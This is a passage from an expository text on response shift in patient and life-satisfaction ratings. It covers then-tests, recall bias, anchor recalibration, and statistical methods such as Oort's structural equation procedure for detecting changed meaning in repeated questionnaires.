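The amputation patients' ratings of their general health fell from 41.4 to 35.0, when they had expected 50.0. They may have been too hopeful, but their standards may also have risen. Someone just home from an amputation may think their health is quite good compared with the days after surgery. Three months later, they may compare it with something better and give a lower rating, even if their body works just as well or better. Peeters and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether this was recalibration.

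In *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout (2013) tried to answer the title's question by having patients value their health in two ways. They interviewed 44 people with recent spinal cord injuries, twice during rehabilitation and once after the patients had gone home. The patients marked their health on a line from death to perfect health, and also did a time trade-off, which has no scale points to reinterpret. Both methods give a value between 0 and 1.

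| | First interview | Forecast for the third | Third interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark on a line | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Time trade-off | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The patients' forecasts on the line appear to have been far too high, while their forecasts on the time trade-off were fairly accurate and, if anything, a little too low. Simple over-optimism should have affected both. Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout tentatively conclude that the patients had foreseen their own adaptation and that their standards on the line had shifted. If so, there was a large improvement that barely showed in the ratings on the line.

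This study is some of the best evidence here that a flat rating can conceal a gain, because it follows the same people over time, but the evidence is still thin. Only about four in ten individual forecasts came within 0.1 of the later answer, whichever method the patients used. The errors on the time trade-off were larger, but they fell more evenly on both sides and so cancelled out in the average. The time trade-off is also only assumed to be free of recalibration. Patients who have gone home to their families may become less willing to give up years of life, for reasons that have little to do with their health.

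### Why people stop at 8

Interviews give some support to Fabian's suggestion that people avoid the top of the scale. For *Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales*, Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) interviewed 100 UK residents for 30 to 60 minutes each. The interviewers asked an ordinary life satisfaction question, then asked people to explain their answer. They asked what a 10 would look like, what would move people up or down a point, and whether they had given the same number at other times in their lives and, if so, whether their lives were equally good at those times. A later version of the paper, *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement*, keeps the main conclusions.

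Many people treated 8 as the top. One wanted to leave "just a little gap" below perfection, and another thought a completely satisfied life would be no fun. A third, who had answered 8, couldn't think of anything that would make life better but still wouldn't go higher. The people who said 10, or could imagine saying it, had quite modest lives in mind and talked about the same things as people who said 8. A 60-year-old woman in a pleasant part of the countryside described good people around her, a good job and enough money, and said she didn't want any more.

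The interviewers thought that people who answered 8 were as satisfied as those who answered 10, but were stricter in scoring. They based this on conversation and had no separate measure of satisfaction to check it against. If they are right, the UK average of about 7.5 just before the pandemic was already close to the highest number many people will give.

People also interpreted "possible" differently in "the best possible life". Most thought of a realistic life, but one man, who owned 1,800 science fiction paperbacks, included every world that a science fiction author had ever invented.

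Respondents also considered different periods of time. Thirty-eight per cent considered their life right now, 12 per cent their whole life, and the rest something in between. Older people were more likely to consider their whole life, and some said they would give a lower number for the present alone because their health was failing or their friends were dying. Someone who takes part in a survey for decades could therefore gradually shift from rating this year to rating their whole life. That would be closer to reconceptualization than to recalibration, since they may be using the same scale to rate a longer period.

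Prati and Senik's formula assumes that people space the numbers evenly, but few of those interviewed described their own scale that way. One man found the last steps up the scale the hardest. Another person thought it would take very little to move from 7 to 8 or 9, but that they would fall to 4 only if they lost their job, house, husband and friends. A one-point rise may therefore represent quite different amounts of satisfaction, even for the same person.

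### The same 7 before and after long COVID

The clearest example of a shock changing what the points on the scale meant comes from a woman with severe long COVID, who answered 7. She had gone back to work part-time and could walk her dog for 20 minutes. For her, an 8 would mean working full-time and walking the dog up a hill, a 9 being able to run again, and a 10 running a local half marathon.

The interviewers asked what those numbers would have meant to her in 2019. She said she had been "a 7 or 8" then too, but she had been running half marathons regularly. Her 9 and 10 had to do with finishing her PhD. She called the two scales totally different and said her life had been much more satisfying before.

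Her account shows roughly how she would rate her earlier state on her current scale, which an ordinary survey doesn't record. If a half marathon is now a 10, she would presumably give her life in 2019 about a 10 today. If her earlier answer was also 7, her state changed by 7 − 10 = −3 and her reporting by 10 − 7 = +3. A survey would have recorded two 7s and might have counted her as fully adapted.

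The weak point in her account is that she had to recall in her interview what a number had meant to her before the pandemic. A person who has lost a great deal may remember the time before as better than it felt. She is also the only such case that Fabian and colleagues describe in detail, because few of the people they met had recently been through a major shock.

Other cases have similar numbers but a different explanation. One interviewee answered 8 or 9 and remarked that this was not at all the life they had wanted when younger. Their idea of a good life had changed, but an 8 may well have meant as much satisfaction as before. Another had got past the worst of their grief at not being able to have a child and was thinking about emergency fostering and taking more risks at work, which is adaptation in the ordinary sense. So the interviewers found real changes in feeling as well as changing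 standards.

In interviews, people answer a satisfaction question in seconds and then spend half an hour explaining their answer, so some of the explanations are probably made up afterwards. One person realized only while talking that health mattered a lot to their answer, and another began to think during the conversation that they might be an 8 after all. Fabian and colleagues also sorted the responses using a framework that already contained scale norming, and they recruited through friends, students and word of mouth. Their interviews are evidence that these habits exist, but they don't measure how common the habits are.

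### Patients explaining their answers

Health researchers have more interviews to draw on. In *Response shifting*, Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues (2026) brought together 14 studies of patients with conditions such as cancer, stroke, arthritis and HIV. The researchers in all 14 studies inferred some form of response shift, and those in ten inferred recalibration.

In one study of stem cell transplant patients, 15 (54%) described recalibration, indicating that they now had a different standard for a good quality of life. Some called their quality of life good for their age, or good considering what they had been through. Sixteen patients also said that their priorities had changed, with family and friends mattering more and money, work and a tidy house mattering less. In another study, men treated for prostate cancer left out their urinary and sexual problems when they rated their health.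 They talked about these problems readily when asked, but didn't think of them as "health".

The most systematic of the 14 studies, *A 'short walk' is longer before radiotherapy than afterwards*, followed cancer patients through radiotherapy. After each answer, interviewers used probes such as "Did you compare yourself to someone or something?" Schick-Makaroff and colleagues report that the comparison had changed in 152 of 342 pairs of earlier and later answers. At first, most patients compared themselves with how they had been before the cancer. Later they might compare themselves with how they had been in the first weeks of treatment, with other patients, or with people their own age.

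The 44% figure needs a comparison with people whose health had not changed, because anyone who answers the same question twice, months apart, may think of different things. The agreement among the 14 studies is also weaker evidence because Schick-Makaroff and colleagues included only studies that had set out to examine response shift. In ten of the studies, the researchers mentioned other possible explanations, including poor memory and patients' difficulty in putting their experience into words.

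However, 51 of the 65 cancer patients in one of the studies showed no sign of response shift when they compared an earlier answer with a new rating of that same earlier time. Most of those 51 said that they were physically unchanged. Among the other 14, 11 now saw some of their earlier symptoms as milder than they had first reported, six saw some as worse, and three of these patients did both.

### How both kinds of evidence can be right

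The experiments mostly suggest that patients really feel better than outsiders expect, while the interviews suggest that patients have lowered their standards. These findings are compatible if the same person can do both.

The two kinds of study also require different judgements. In the ranking test, a lung patient can use a common standard, a list of 24 other conditions, to decide whether breathlessness is worse than insomnia or migraines. When the same patient rates their own life without a list, they may compare it with last winter in hospital. People can tell whether the past minute was pleasant without deciding what the best possible life would be, so someone whose standard for life as a whole has fallen sharply might still report momentary moods on much the same scale as before.

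Riis and colleagues found that dialysis patients' moods were close to normal. In one of the studies that Schick-Makaroff and colleagues reviewed, patients said that when they began treatment they settled on a new standard, that life on dialysis was worth living. Accepting that standard may have made them feel better as well as answer differently, as in Fabian's shift in reference point.

Averages can also hide recalibration that interviews reveal. If some patients become stricter and others more lenient, a group comparison may show no recalibration, even though many individual scores have changed in meaning.

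It is harder to say how much each process contributes. Suppose an illness lowers a patient's latent satisfaction from 80 to 50, they adapt until it reaches 65, and they then report 72 because their standard has dropped. An experimenter who concluded that the patient had adapted and an interviewer who concluded that they had recalibrated would both be right. Of the 22 points between 50 and 72, 15 come from a change in feeling and seven from a change in reporting.

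The seven-point figure comes from the experiment on perfect health, and nobody knows whether illness shifts people's standards as much as comparing themselves with a 20-year-old instead of someone their own age does. If it does, recalibration would account for less than half of the 18-point gap between lung patients and people who imagined being lung patients. Adaptation therefore probably explains more of the gap for an average patient with a stable chronic illness. This is a poor guide to someone whose life has just changed drastically, since the woman with long COVID had lowered her standard enough to hide her entire loss.

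## Asking people to rate their past again

The woman with long COVID compared her old scale with her new one only because an interviewer asked her about it at length. In a then-test, people rate an earlier state again by their current standards, which gives researchers the same kind of comparison from one extra question.

Take a patient who is about to start chemotherapy and rates their fatigue from 0 (none) to 10 (the worst they can imagine).

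1. Before treatment, the patient answers 4.
2. Three months later, the patient answers 5.
3. Straight after that, a nurse asks how tired the patient now thinks they were before treatment. The patient answers 2.

The raw change is 5 − 4 = +1, so the treatment seems to have made the patient only slightly more tired. By the patient's current standard, however, the change is 5 − 2 = +3. The recalibration is the difference between the two ratings of the same earlier state, 2 − 4 = −2. Adding this to +3 gives the raw change of +1. Presumably the patient learned during chemotherapy what severe exhaustion is like, so their old tiredness now seems mild.

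A nurse who asks patients to rate their past health again has to word the question carefully, because a patient who repeats the old score adds no new information. In *Is there a response shift in generic health-related quality of life*, a study of patients six months after brain tumour surgery, a research nurse told them to judge their earlier health afresh rather than remember and copy their old answers.

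The calculation is right only if the patient remembers how tired they were three months ago and uses the same standard for both the 5 and the 2. It also treats any error in the original 4 as recalibration. Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen (2011) list several such errors in *Measures of Program Effectiveness Based on Retrospective Pretest Data*. People may exaggerate their problems to get a place on a course or to justify how upset they are, and a patient on strong drugs may be unable to give a sensible rating at all. In these cases the later rating could well be more accurate even though the person's standard hasn't changed.

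### Dentures and implants

A then-test can reverse the conclusion about whether a treatment worked. Ring, Höfer and colleagues (2005), in *Response shift masks the treatment impact on patient reported outcomes (PROs)*, studied 117 people in Dublin and Belfast who had lost all their teeth. Each patient named the five areas of life that mattered most to them, rated how each was going, and divided 100 points among them by importance, which gave a quality-of-life score from 0 to 100. The patients then received the best new dentures available.

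The patients' average score was 75.0 before treatment and 73.2 three months later, so the dentures appeared to have had no effect. But when the patients rated their earlier lives again, the average was only 69.2. Compared with that baseline, 73.2 was a significant improvement.

Asking people to rate their past again can also shrink the measured benefit of a treatment. In *How peoples’ ratings of dental implant treatment change over time?*, 98 patients answered a questionnaire about problems with their mouths. Looking back, they rated their mouths before treatment as less bad than they had said at the time, so the measured benefit shrank. It shrank most among 14 patients who had received overdentures, which clip onto implants.

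| | Before | After | Then-test | Raw change | Change on today's standard | Recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New dentures (higher is better) | 75.0 | 73.2 | 69.2 | −1.8 | +4.0 | −5.8 |
| Implants, all patients (lower is better) | 36.4 | 12.7 | 32.4 | −23.7 | −19.7 | −4.0 |
| Implants, overdentures only (lower is better) | 56.9 | 18.7 | 45.3 | −38.2 | −26.6 | −11.6 |

The implants helped on either calculation, so the correction affects only the size of the benefit. For the dentures, the correction determines whether they appear to have helped at all, and the evidence is weaker than the significance test suggests. Three months after treatment, 81% of the patients named at least one area of life that they hadn't named before. The follow-up score covered the new areas and the then-test covered the old ones, so a patient who had dropped an area that was going badly could show a gain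 that had nothing to do with teeth. Few patients had named their teeth before treatment. Only 5% gave something like eating, talking or dentures as their first area, whereas 46% gave family.

Everyone in this phase of the trial got new dentures, so there was no untreated group to compare them with. Ring and colleagues also concede that if the original ratings were right and the later ones wrong, there was no treatment effect.

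### Working out the past from the present

The main objection to the then-test is recall bias, meaning that people don't remember their earlier state accurately. Random errors would mostly cancel out in a large group. The more serious worry is that people mostly infer what the past must have been like instead of remembering it.

The psychologist Michael Ross described how they might do this, in what became known as the implicit theory of change. As Vanier and colleagues summarize it, people first assess how they are now. They then apply a belief about whether, and how much, they are likely to have changed. If e is the change a person believes has happened, their rating of the past is

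R = today's rating − e

The chemotherapy patient might not remember their earlier fatigue at all. If they rate their fatigue at 5 today and believe that chemotherapy adds about three points, they will rate their earlier fatigue at 2, the same answer a patient with a perfect memory and a new standard would give. A researcher who subtracts the 2 from the 5 then reports the patient's belief about the treatment's effect as the effect itself. A company that used then-tests to judge an app update would have the same problem, since it could improve the result by telling users how bad the old version had been.

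*Retrospective and Concurrent Self-Reports* (Schwarz, 2007) describes the best-known evidence, an experiment by Ross and Michael Conway. Students took a study skills course that, as Ross and Conway expected, did not improve their skills on any objective measure. Afterwards, the students recalled their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, even though they had an incentive to recall those ratings accurately.

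Changed standards alone would not explain why the students reported an improvement. If the course had taught them what good studying looks like and made them stricter, they would have marked down both their past and their present skills. Since those skills had not changed, the two ratings should have matched.

People can also go wrong by assuming too little change, which in the equation means an e too close to zero. Schwarz cites a study in which patients with chronic pain kept daily pain diaries and later rated the past week from memory. Those in a lot of pain when they looked back remembered the week as worse than their diaries showed, and those in little pain remembered it as better.

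These two beliefs distort a then-test in different ways, which helps in interpreting the dental results. The implant patients' second rating of their earlier state was 32.4, between their original 36.4 and their present 12.7. A belief in great improvement would have pushed the second rating up, but assuming too little change would produce this result. So would honest recalibration, or patients exaggerating their problems at the start because they wanted implants. The denture patients' second rating was 69.2, below both their original 75.0 and their present 73.2. A simple pull towards the present can't explain this, but a belief that good dentures must have helped can.

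Ring and colleagues reply that memory probably played little part, because getting dentures is a memorable event and each patient had many ratings to make, three months apart. Patients were therefore unlikely to be trying to repeat their old numbers. But this does little to rule out the influence of an implicit theory of change, since people also expect a memorable treatment to have worked.

George Howard's team, which first proposed the then-test, offers a better reply. According to Nimon and colleagues, the team found that improvements calculated from then-tests agreed more closely with objective measures of change than improvements calculated from the original ratings did. If all the trainees had simply answered from a belief that courses work, their answers would not have shown who had improved most. Howard's team advised caution because correlations between change scores raise statistical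 problems. The people who improved most may also have noticed their improvement, which would make their beliefs about their progress more accurate even if they didn't remember where they began.

### What patients are thinking of

Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, checked both assumptions by asking 24 cancer patients to think aloud as they answered questions in three interviews. The patients answered seven questions before radiotherapy, answered them again on the last day of treatment, and then completed a then-test. The first interview was usually about six weeks before the other two.

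The researchers found that patients used different standards of comparison 83 times between the follow-up and the then-test, which took place on the same day, and 70 times between the original rating and the follow-up, which were weeks apart. If the then-test works, patients should change their standard less between the two same-day ratings.

The count is strict, though. One woman rated her quality of life at the end of treatment as 3 out of 7, comparing it with her life before cancer. She then rated the week before treatment as 7, comparing it with how she was now. The researchers counted this as two standards, but acknowledge that a then-test may require people to judge the past against the present.

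The evidence about memory is more damaging. Out of 162 answers to the then-test, only 60 referred to the same period as the original answer and described it in the same way. In 57, both the period and the description were different. For example, a woman with colorectal cancer first said that she had worried "very much", thinking of when she found a growth and realized she had to see a doctor. In the then-test she said "a little", thinking of the weeks between diagnosis and treatment. A researcher who saw only the numbers would call this two-point drop on the four-point scale recalibration, but she was rating a different period and may have remembered both accurately.

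The interviewers also reminded these patients of the first interview and gave them time to think back. People usually do a then-test on paper, without that help. But the study covered only 24 patients, all well enough for long interviews, so it can't show how often such mix-ups happen elsewhere.

The layout of the questionnaire also affects the answers. Howard's team had people rate their present state and then immediately rate their past on the same item, so that they would judge both from one point of view. This also invites them to show an improvement. Nimon and colleagues assigned people on training courses to four versions of a then-test, with or without a rating before the course, and with the questions about present and past either side by side or on separate forms. Separate forms gave the least biased estimates of the courses' effects, and side-by-side questions gave the most biased.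 The case for separating the questions to limit wishful answers is therefore better supported than the case for keeping them together to get a single standard.

Waiting longer can also change the correction. In *Impact of Response Shift on Time to Deterioration in Quality of Life*, breast cancer patients rated the same baseline again on two later occasions. On the first, they rated their earlier fatigue 1.8 points lower on a 100-point scale than they had originally, a small but significant difference. By the second, the difference was no longer significant. Their ratings of their earlier general health dropped by a negligible 0.6 points on the first occasion and a significant 3.7 on the second. Both patterns could occur if patients' standards keep changing during treatment, because patients answer each then-test using their current standards. Fading memories or changing beliefs about the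 treatment could explain the patterns equally well.

### Separating memory from standards

A gap between the original rating and the then-test shows that something has changed, but not what. Blome and Augustin (2016), in *Measuring change in subjective well-being*, note that many researchers interpret such a gap as recalibration and trust the then-test, while others interpret it as recall bias and trust the original rating. They review several attempts to measure recalibration and recall bias separately.

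One is a recall test, in which people also try to remember their original answer. Suppose the chemotherapy patient first answered 4, now thinks they answered 3, and gives 2 on the then-test. A researcher would attribute one point of the gap to memory and the other to recalibration. But few people remember a number they ticked months ago. A patient who remembers their fatigue perfectly, but not the number, may work out what they "must have" answered on today's scale and say 2. The researcher would then attribute the whole gap to memory, although all of it came from recalibration.

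Carolyn Schwartz and colleagues tried to separate recall bias from recalibration by asking people with multiple sclerosis to report again on their earlier use of walking aids, a fact that shouldn't depend on an internal standard. Any discrepancy in those reports had to come from memory, so they subtracted it, as a share of the variance, from the discrepancy in ratings of things like fatigue. Blome and Augustin doubt that people remember feelings as well as they remember using walking aids. If people remember feelings less well, the method removes too little recall bias and overestimates recalibration.

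In anchor recalibration, people describe in their own words what the best and worst ends of the scale mean to them, and do so again at follow-up. They then place their old descriptions on the new scale, so researchers don't need to ask about their past state. Researchers extend the new scale at both ends in case an old description is more extreme than either of the new ones, according to *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, a review of 150 studies by Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023).

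If the old bottom of a 0-to-10 scale now belongs at L and the old top at U, an old answer x becomes

L + x(U − L)/10

Suppose the chemotherapy patient originally described the worst imaginable fatigue as falling asleep on the sofa by seven, and now describes it as being too weak to sit up in bed. They place the old description at 5 on the new scale and leave 0 where it was. The old scale fits into the lower half of the new one, so the original rating of 4 becomes 2. The then-test also gave 2, but it required the patient to remember how tired they had been.

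The method also measures how much the patient's scale has stretched, which a then-test does not. One step on the new scale covers as much fatigue as two steps on the old one, so today's 5 would have been a 10 before treatment, the most fatigue the patient could then imagine. If a then-test had given 1 instead of 2, the one-point difference would be an estimate of recall bias.

All this depends on people spacing the numbers evenly, which few of the people Fabian and colleagues interviewed seemed to do. It also depends on their being able to place the old descriptions on the new scale, and the patients who tried this often couldn't tell whether an old description matched the new one or, if it didn't, which was more extreme. For example, someone might once have described the worst possible life as being unable to walk, and now describe it as being a burden to their children. These are different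 fears, and the old one may have no place on the new scale.

To get round this, Blome and Augustin propose that people start by describing every answer option in their own words, not just the two ends. At follow-up, they would fill in the questionnaire as usual, then read their old descriptions and fill it in again as if those still applied. The difference between the two sets of answers would be the recalibration, and nobody would have to compare one end point with another. A description such as "very tired most days" could still mean something different to the same person a year later, so people would need to write down things like how many stairs they can climb. Writing all this out would take so long that Blome and Augustin recommend the method only for short questionnaires.

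## Statistical tests for changed meaning in repeated questionnaires

A then-test requires an extra question and depends on respondents remembering accurately. Statisticians can also look for changed meaning in the answers people gave at the time, provided the questionnaire included several questions about the same thing. Suppose a group of patients report more trouble with walking and stairs than they did a year ago, but slightly less pain. If the three answers used to rise and fall together, the patients may have started to answer the pain question differently, though their pain may also really have eased.

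### An answer as a straight line

These tests use latent-variable models, in which a hidden state produces the answers to several questions. For each question,

answer = intercept + loading × state + noise

The intercept is the average answer of people whose state is 0. The loading is how many points the answer rises when the state rises by one. Noise is everything else that affects the answer, such as poor sleep or a misread question. Together, the intercept and loading make up the reporting function, simplified to a straight line.

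Researchers can't observe the state directly, so they estimate the loadings from covariances, which measure how much two answers rise and fall together across people. If the noise in different questions is unrelated, the covariance between questions A and B equals A's loading times B's loading times the variance of the state. Dividing this by the covariance between C and B gives A's loading divided by C's. The state has no natural units, so researchers usually set its average to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 at the first survey.

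In this example, the state is physical health, scored from 0 to 10 to keep the arithmetic simple, and the pain question runs from 0 (unbearable pain) to 10 (no pain). The question has an intercept of 2.0 and a loading of 0.8. The patients' average health is 5, so their average answer is 2.0 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.0. A year later their average health has fallen to 4.5 but the intercept has risen to 2.5, so their average answer is 2.5 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 6.1.

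The patients' health got worse, but their answer rose by 0.1. The worse health lowered it by 0.4 (0.8 × −0.5), and the higher intercept raised it by 0.5. These two effects are the two bracketed terms in the formula for the tenant's flat.

A researcher who had only the pain question would see 6.0 and 6.1. The evidence that health fell has to come from the other questions, which we can give the same intercept and loading to start with:

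| Average answer | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 6.0 | 5.6 | −0.4 |
| Stairs | 6.0 | 5.6 | −0.4 |
| Pain | 6.0 | 6.1 | +0.1 |

If health fell by 0.5, the walking and stairs answers match what the old line predicts, and only the pain question needs a new intercept. But the same averages would arise if health had risen by 0.125 and the patients had become stricter about both walking and stairs, lowering those two intercepts by 0.5. Researchers prefer the first explanation because it needs one changed intercept instead of two. That is a reasonable assumption, but the averages cannot confirm it. Sawatzky and colleagues note that latent-variable methods can detect response shift only when it affects a minority of the questions and a majority of the people.

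### Shifts that leave no trace

Now suppose the patients have spent the year among people who are much sicker, and have come to rate everything more generously. All three intercepts rise to 2.5, and all three average answers are 6.1. The old line fits these answers perfectly if the state is 5.125, so a researcher would report a slight improvement in health when it had really fallen by half a point. The model counts the shift in standards as a change in the hidden state, and no test of fit would reveal the error. This is a serious gap, because the rescaling model of life satisfaction predicts a general change of standard.

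A star score or a single question about life satisfaction can't be tested for changed meaning on its own. Each survey gives one average, but there are three unknowns (the state, the intercept and the loading), which is the same identification problem as in the rescaling model. Surveying more people only makes the average more precise. Carlier, van Eeden and colleagues (2019), in *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology*, therefore regard these tests as suitable for measures with several questions and a then-test as suitable for a single question.

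### Oort's procedure

In 2005, Frans Oort published what is now the most widely used statistical procedure for finding response shift. It uses structural equation modelling, a family of methods for fitting several equations like the one above at once. *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift* (Verdam, Oort and Sprangers, 2021) explains the procedure with an imaginary questionnaire for cancer patients. Three questions reflect physical health (nausea, pain and fatigue), three reflect mental health (anxiety, sadness and happiness), and three reflect social health (relations with family, friends and colleagues). The patients answer before and after chemotherapy, and the researchers analyse the answers in four steps.

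1. They establish a measurement model, which specifies the questions that reflect each hidden state, and check that it fits the answers from both occasions. The intercepts and loadings can differ between occasions.
2. They force every intercept and loading to be the same on both occasions, and test whether the model now fits significantly worse. If it doesn't, they have found no evidence against measurement invariance, the condition that the same underlying state produces the same answers at different times.
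3. If the fit is worse, they look for the cause by releasing one intercept or loading at a time. They keep the release that improves the fit most, then search again until further releases add little.
4. They compare the averages of the hidden states on the two occasions, with the detected shifts left in the model. Oort calls the difference "true" change.

In step 3, a changed intercept indicates recalibration. Patients who get used to nausea, for example, may report less of it than before at the same level of physical health. A changed loading indicates reprioritization, as when answers about anxiety come to reflect mental health more strongly because patients are worried about whether the treatment is working. A changed pattern of loadings, in which a loading becomes zero or stops being zero, indicates reconceptualization. For example, answers about work relations might be unrelated to physical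 health before chemotherapy but depend on it afterwards.

Write τ for a question's intercept, λ for its loading and κ for the average state. The change in the average answer then has three parts:

(τ₂ − τ₁) + (λ₂ − λ₁)κ₂ + λ₁(κ₂ − κ₁)

The change in the average answer can be divided into the contributions of recalibration, of reprioritization or reconceptualization, and of true change. Since researchers usually set κ₁, the average underlying state at the first measurement, to 0, a changed loading affects the average answer only if the average state has also changed. Even if patients completely reordered their priorities, the estimated effect on the average answer would be zero as long as their average health stayed the same.

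Loadings also match priorities less closely than the names suggest. When the car-crash patient came to care more about friendship, friendship had more influence on their quality of life. In Oort's model, the influence runs from the hidden state to the answers. Testa, Di Cuonzo and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in health-related quality of life measures*, propose a different procedure for cases where the things asked about make up the state. Nausea, for example, lowers a patient's quality of life, but a low quality of life doesn't usually cause nausea.

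Each step can also lead to errors. In step 2, a study with low statistical power will probably miss a real response shift, as *Power analyses for measurement model misspecification and response shift detection* explains, so a small study that finds no shift has not shown that people's answers kept their meaning. In step 3, releasing the intercept for family relations may improve the fit exactly as much as releasing the one for friendships, and releasing either may make releasing the other unnecessary. The researchers must then decide which shift is more plausible for these patients. Verdam and colleagues accept that researchers may decide differently, and suggest repeating the search in several orders to see which shifts recur.

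Carlier and colleagues' own study shows how much depends on step 1. They studied 206 psychiatric outpatients who answered 37 questions about seven kinds of symptom twice, on average 19 weeks apart. They found reconceptualization in the questions about depression and reprioritization in those about physical and cognitive complaints, but no recalibration. However, their measurement model fitted poorly. It scored 0.87 before treatment and 0.92 afterwards on an index where 1 is the best possible fit and they required more than 0.95. If the questions did not reflect the seven hidden states very well, finding no recalibration is weak evidence that the patients' standards stayed the same.

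### Cancer patients before and after surgery

Oort and colleagues first applied the procedure to patients with newly diagnosed cancer, who answered questionnaires before surgery and again three months later. In *The Impact of Response Shift on the Assessment of Change*, Verdam, Oort and Sprangers reanalysed the data to estimate how much response shift affected the measured change. Of the 170 patients, 52 had cervical cancer, 46 oesophageal, 43 pancreatic and 29 lung cancer. The researchers used nine scores for each patient to model three hidden states: physical health, mental health and fitness.

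They found four response shifts. The table gives the average changes in the four affected scores, and in physical functioning for comparison. The unit is the standard deviation of the patients' individual changes, and a minus sign means worsening.

| Score | Observed change | Response shift | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical functioning | −0.51 | none found | −0.51 |
| Ability to carry out daily roles | −0.28 | +0.19 (recalibration) | −0.47 |
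| Bodily pain | −0.25 | +0.17 (recalibration) | −0.42 |
| Social functioning | −0.09 | −0.10 (reprioritization) | +0.01 |
| General health | −0.01 | +0.14 (reconceptualization) | −0.15 |

For daily roles and for pain, recalibration hid about 40% of the decline. General health appeared unchanged because improved mental health offset a decline of 0.15. Patients' answers about general health reflected only their fitness before surgery, but afterwards they also reflected mental health.

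The correction made less difference to the hidden states. With it, physical health fell by 0.72 rather than 0.59, and mental health rose by 0.48 rather than 0.45. Verdam and colleagues call the overall impact small, which is fair for this study. A hospital that used the whole questionnaire would have reached the same conclusion with or without the correction, though one that asked only about general health would have concluded that its patients' health had not changed.

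Calling this result "recalibration" goes further than the data justify. Patients reported less pain after surgery than the model predicted from their other physical answers. Their idea of severe pain may have changed. But Verdam and colleagues point out in their later paper that painkillers would have the same effect, because they reduce pain without helping anyone to climb stairs. In that case, the patients would have been using the pain scale as before, and "correcting" their answers would be a mistake. Similarly, someone whose family has taken over the housework may report few problems with daily roles because there is less left to do.

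A violation of measurement invariance is evidence that the relation between a question and the hidden state has changed, but it doesn't identify the psychological reason. Verdam and colleagues suggest adding possible reasons to the model, such as ways of coping or the people patients compare themselves with. If the pain answers shifted most among patients whose comparisons had changed, and no more among those taking painkillers than among those not taking them, recalibration would be a much better explanation.

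### Item response, regression and tree methods

A straight line is a crude description of a question that offers only "never", "rarely", "sometimes" and "often". Item response models describe the probability of each answer instead. In one common version, the probability that someone answers "sometimes" or "often" is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(S − b)))

where S is the person's state. The difficulty, b, is the level of the state at which the probability is one half, and the discrimination, a, sets how steeply the probability rises around that level. Suppose the question is about tiredness, with a at 1 and b at 5. A patient whose tiredness is 5 has a 50% chance of answering "sometimes" or "often". If patients become stricter about what counts as being tired and b rises to 6, an equally tired patient has a 27% chance.

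A change in difficulty indicates recalibration, and a change in discrimination indicates reprioritization. The simpler Rasch models give every question the same discrimination, so they can only detect recalibration. Guilleux, Blanchin and Vanier (2015), in *RespOnse Shift ALgorithm in Item response theory (ROSALI) for response shift detection*, used item response models in a step-by-step search like Oort's. Their algorithm can handle missing answers, which helps when the sickest patients may be the most likely to skip a survey. Verdam, Oort and Sprangers (2015), in *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change*, adapted Oort's procedure to questions with a few fixed answers. Both approaches can locate a shift in one question, but they need the other questions for comparison.

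In regression methods, researchers predict each patient's score from other facts, such as diagnosis and treatment, then follow the residual, the actual score minus the predicted one. If a patient's residuals drift away from zero over time, the meaning of the score may have changed for that patient. Researchers can analyze a single overall rating this way, but then any influence on it that they failed to measure, such as a divorce or a new grandchild, will look like response shift.

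Classification and regression trees sort patients into groups by repeatedly splitting them on clinical facts, such as whether the disease has progressed. A group whose disease got worse while its scores improved may have recalibrated its scale. With a random forest, which combines many trees, researchers can rank areas of life by how well each predicts the overall rating. If family moves above mobility in the ranking between two surveys, that suggests reprioritization. Such a shift matches what happened to the car-crash patient more closely than a changed loading does.

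Analyzing patients in separate groups can reveal response shifts that cancel out in the overall average because some patients become stricter and others more lenient. *Identifying patterns of adaptation in breast cancer patients with cancer‐related fatigue* grouped patients whose residuals followed similar paths, then ran Oort's procedure separately in each group and found several forms of response shift in every group. But testing several small groups also makes chance findings more likely.

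### 130 studies out of 150, but 793 effects out of 4,868

In Sawatzky and colleagues' 2023 review, 130 of 150 studies (87%) found at least one response shift. But a study usually tests for many possible shifts, which the reviewers call effects, and the studies detected only 793 of the 4,868 effects they tested for (16%).

| Method | Studies | Studies finding a shift | Effects tested | Effects showing a shift |
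|---|---|---|---|---|
| Then-test | 82 | 86.6% | 1,004 | 39.2% |
| Structural equation models | 44 | 79.5% | 3,139 | 7.7% |
| Item response and Rasch models | 3 | 100% | 81 | 25.9% |
| Trees and other methods that classify patients | 11 | 81.8% | 44 | 81.8% |

The two overall rates differ so much because a study needs only one positive effect to count as having found response shift, and the average study tested 32. If nobody's answers ever changed their meaning, and each study ran 32 independent tests with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, about 81% of studies (1 − 0.95³²) would still report at least one response shift. Real tests within a study are not independent, and step 2 of Oort's procedure is meant to prevent such false alarms. Chance is also unlikely to explain a rate of 39% for then-tests. Still, we can learn almost nothing about how common response shift is from the fact that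 87% of studies found it.

The 16% is not a good estimate either. Researchers who use structural equation models can test every intercept and loading on a questionnaire, about 71 effects per study, but their method can only pick out a minority of the questions. These studies supplied nearly two thirds of all the effects, so they pull the overall rate down. In a later analysis of 171 studies, Sawatzky and colleagues put the rate at about one in five after adjusting for differences between studies. The recorded features of the studies explained two fifths of the variation in whether researchers detected a shift, and the choice of method accounted for almost half of that. The patients' age, sex, illness and treatment explained none of it. I doubt that a stroke and a course of dental treatment change people's standards equally often, so I suspect the differences between methods are hiding the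 differences between patients.

When researchers reported effect sizes, the median for recalibration was mostly between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, which is small by the usual rule of thumb. The median for reprioritization and reconceptualization rarely exceeded 0.15, perhaps partly because a changed loading has little effect on an average. Effects varied widely around these medians, and a quarter of the then-test effects were larger than 0.38.

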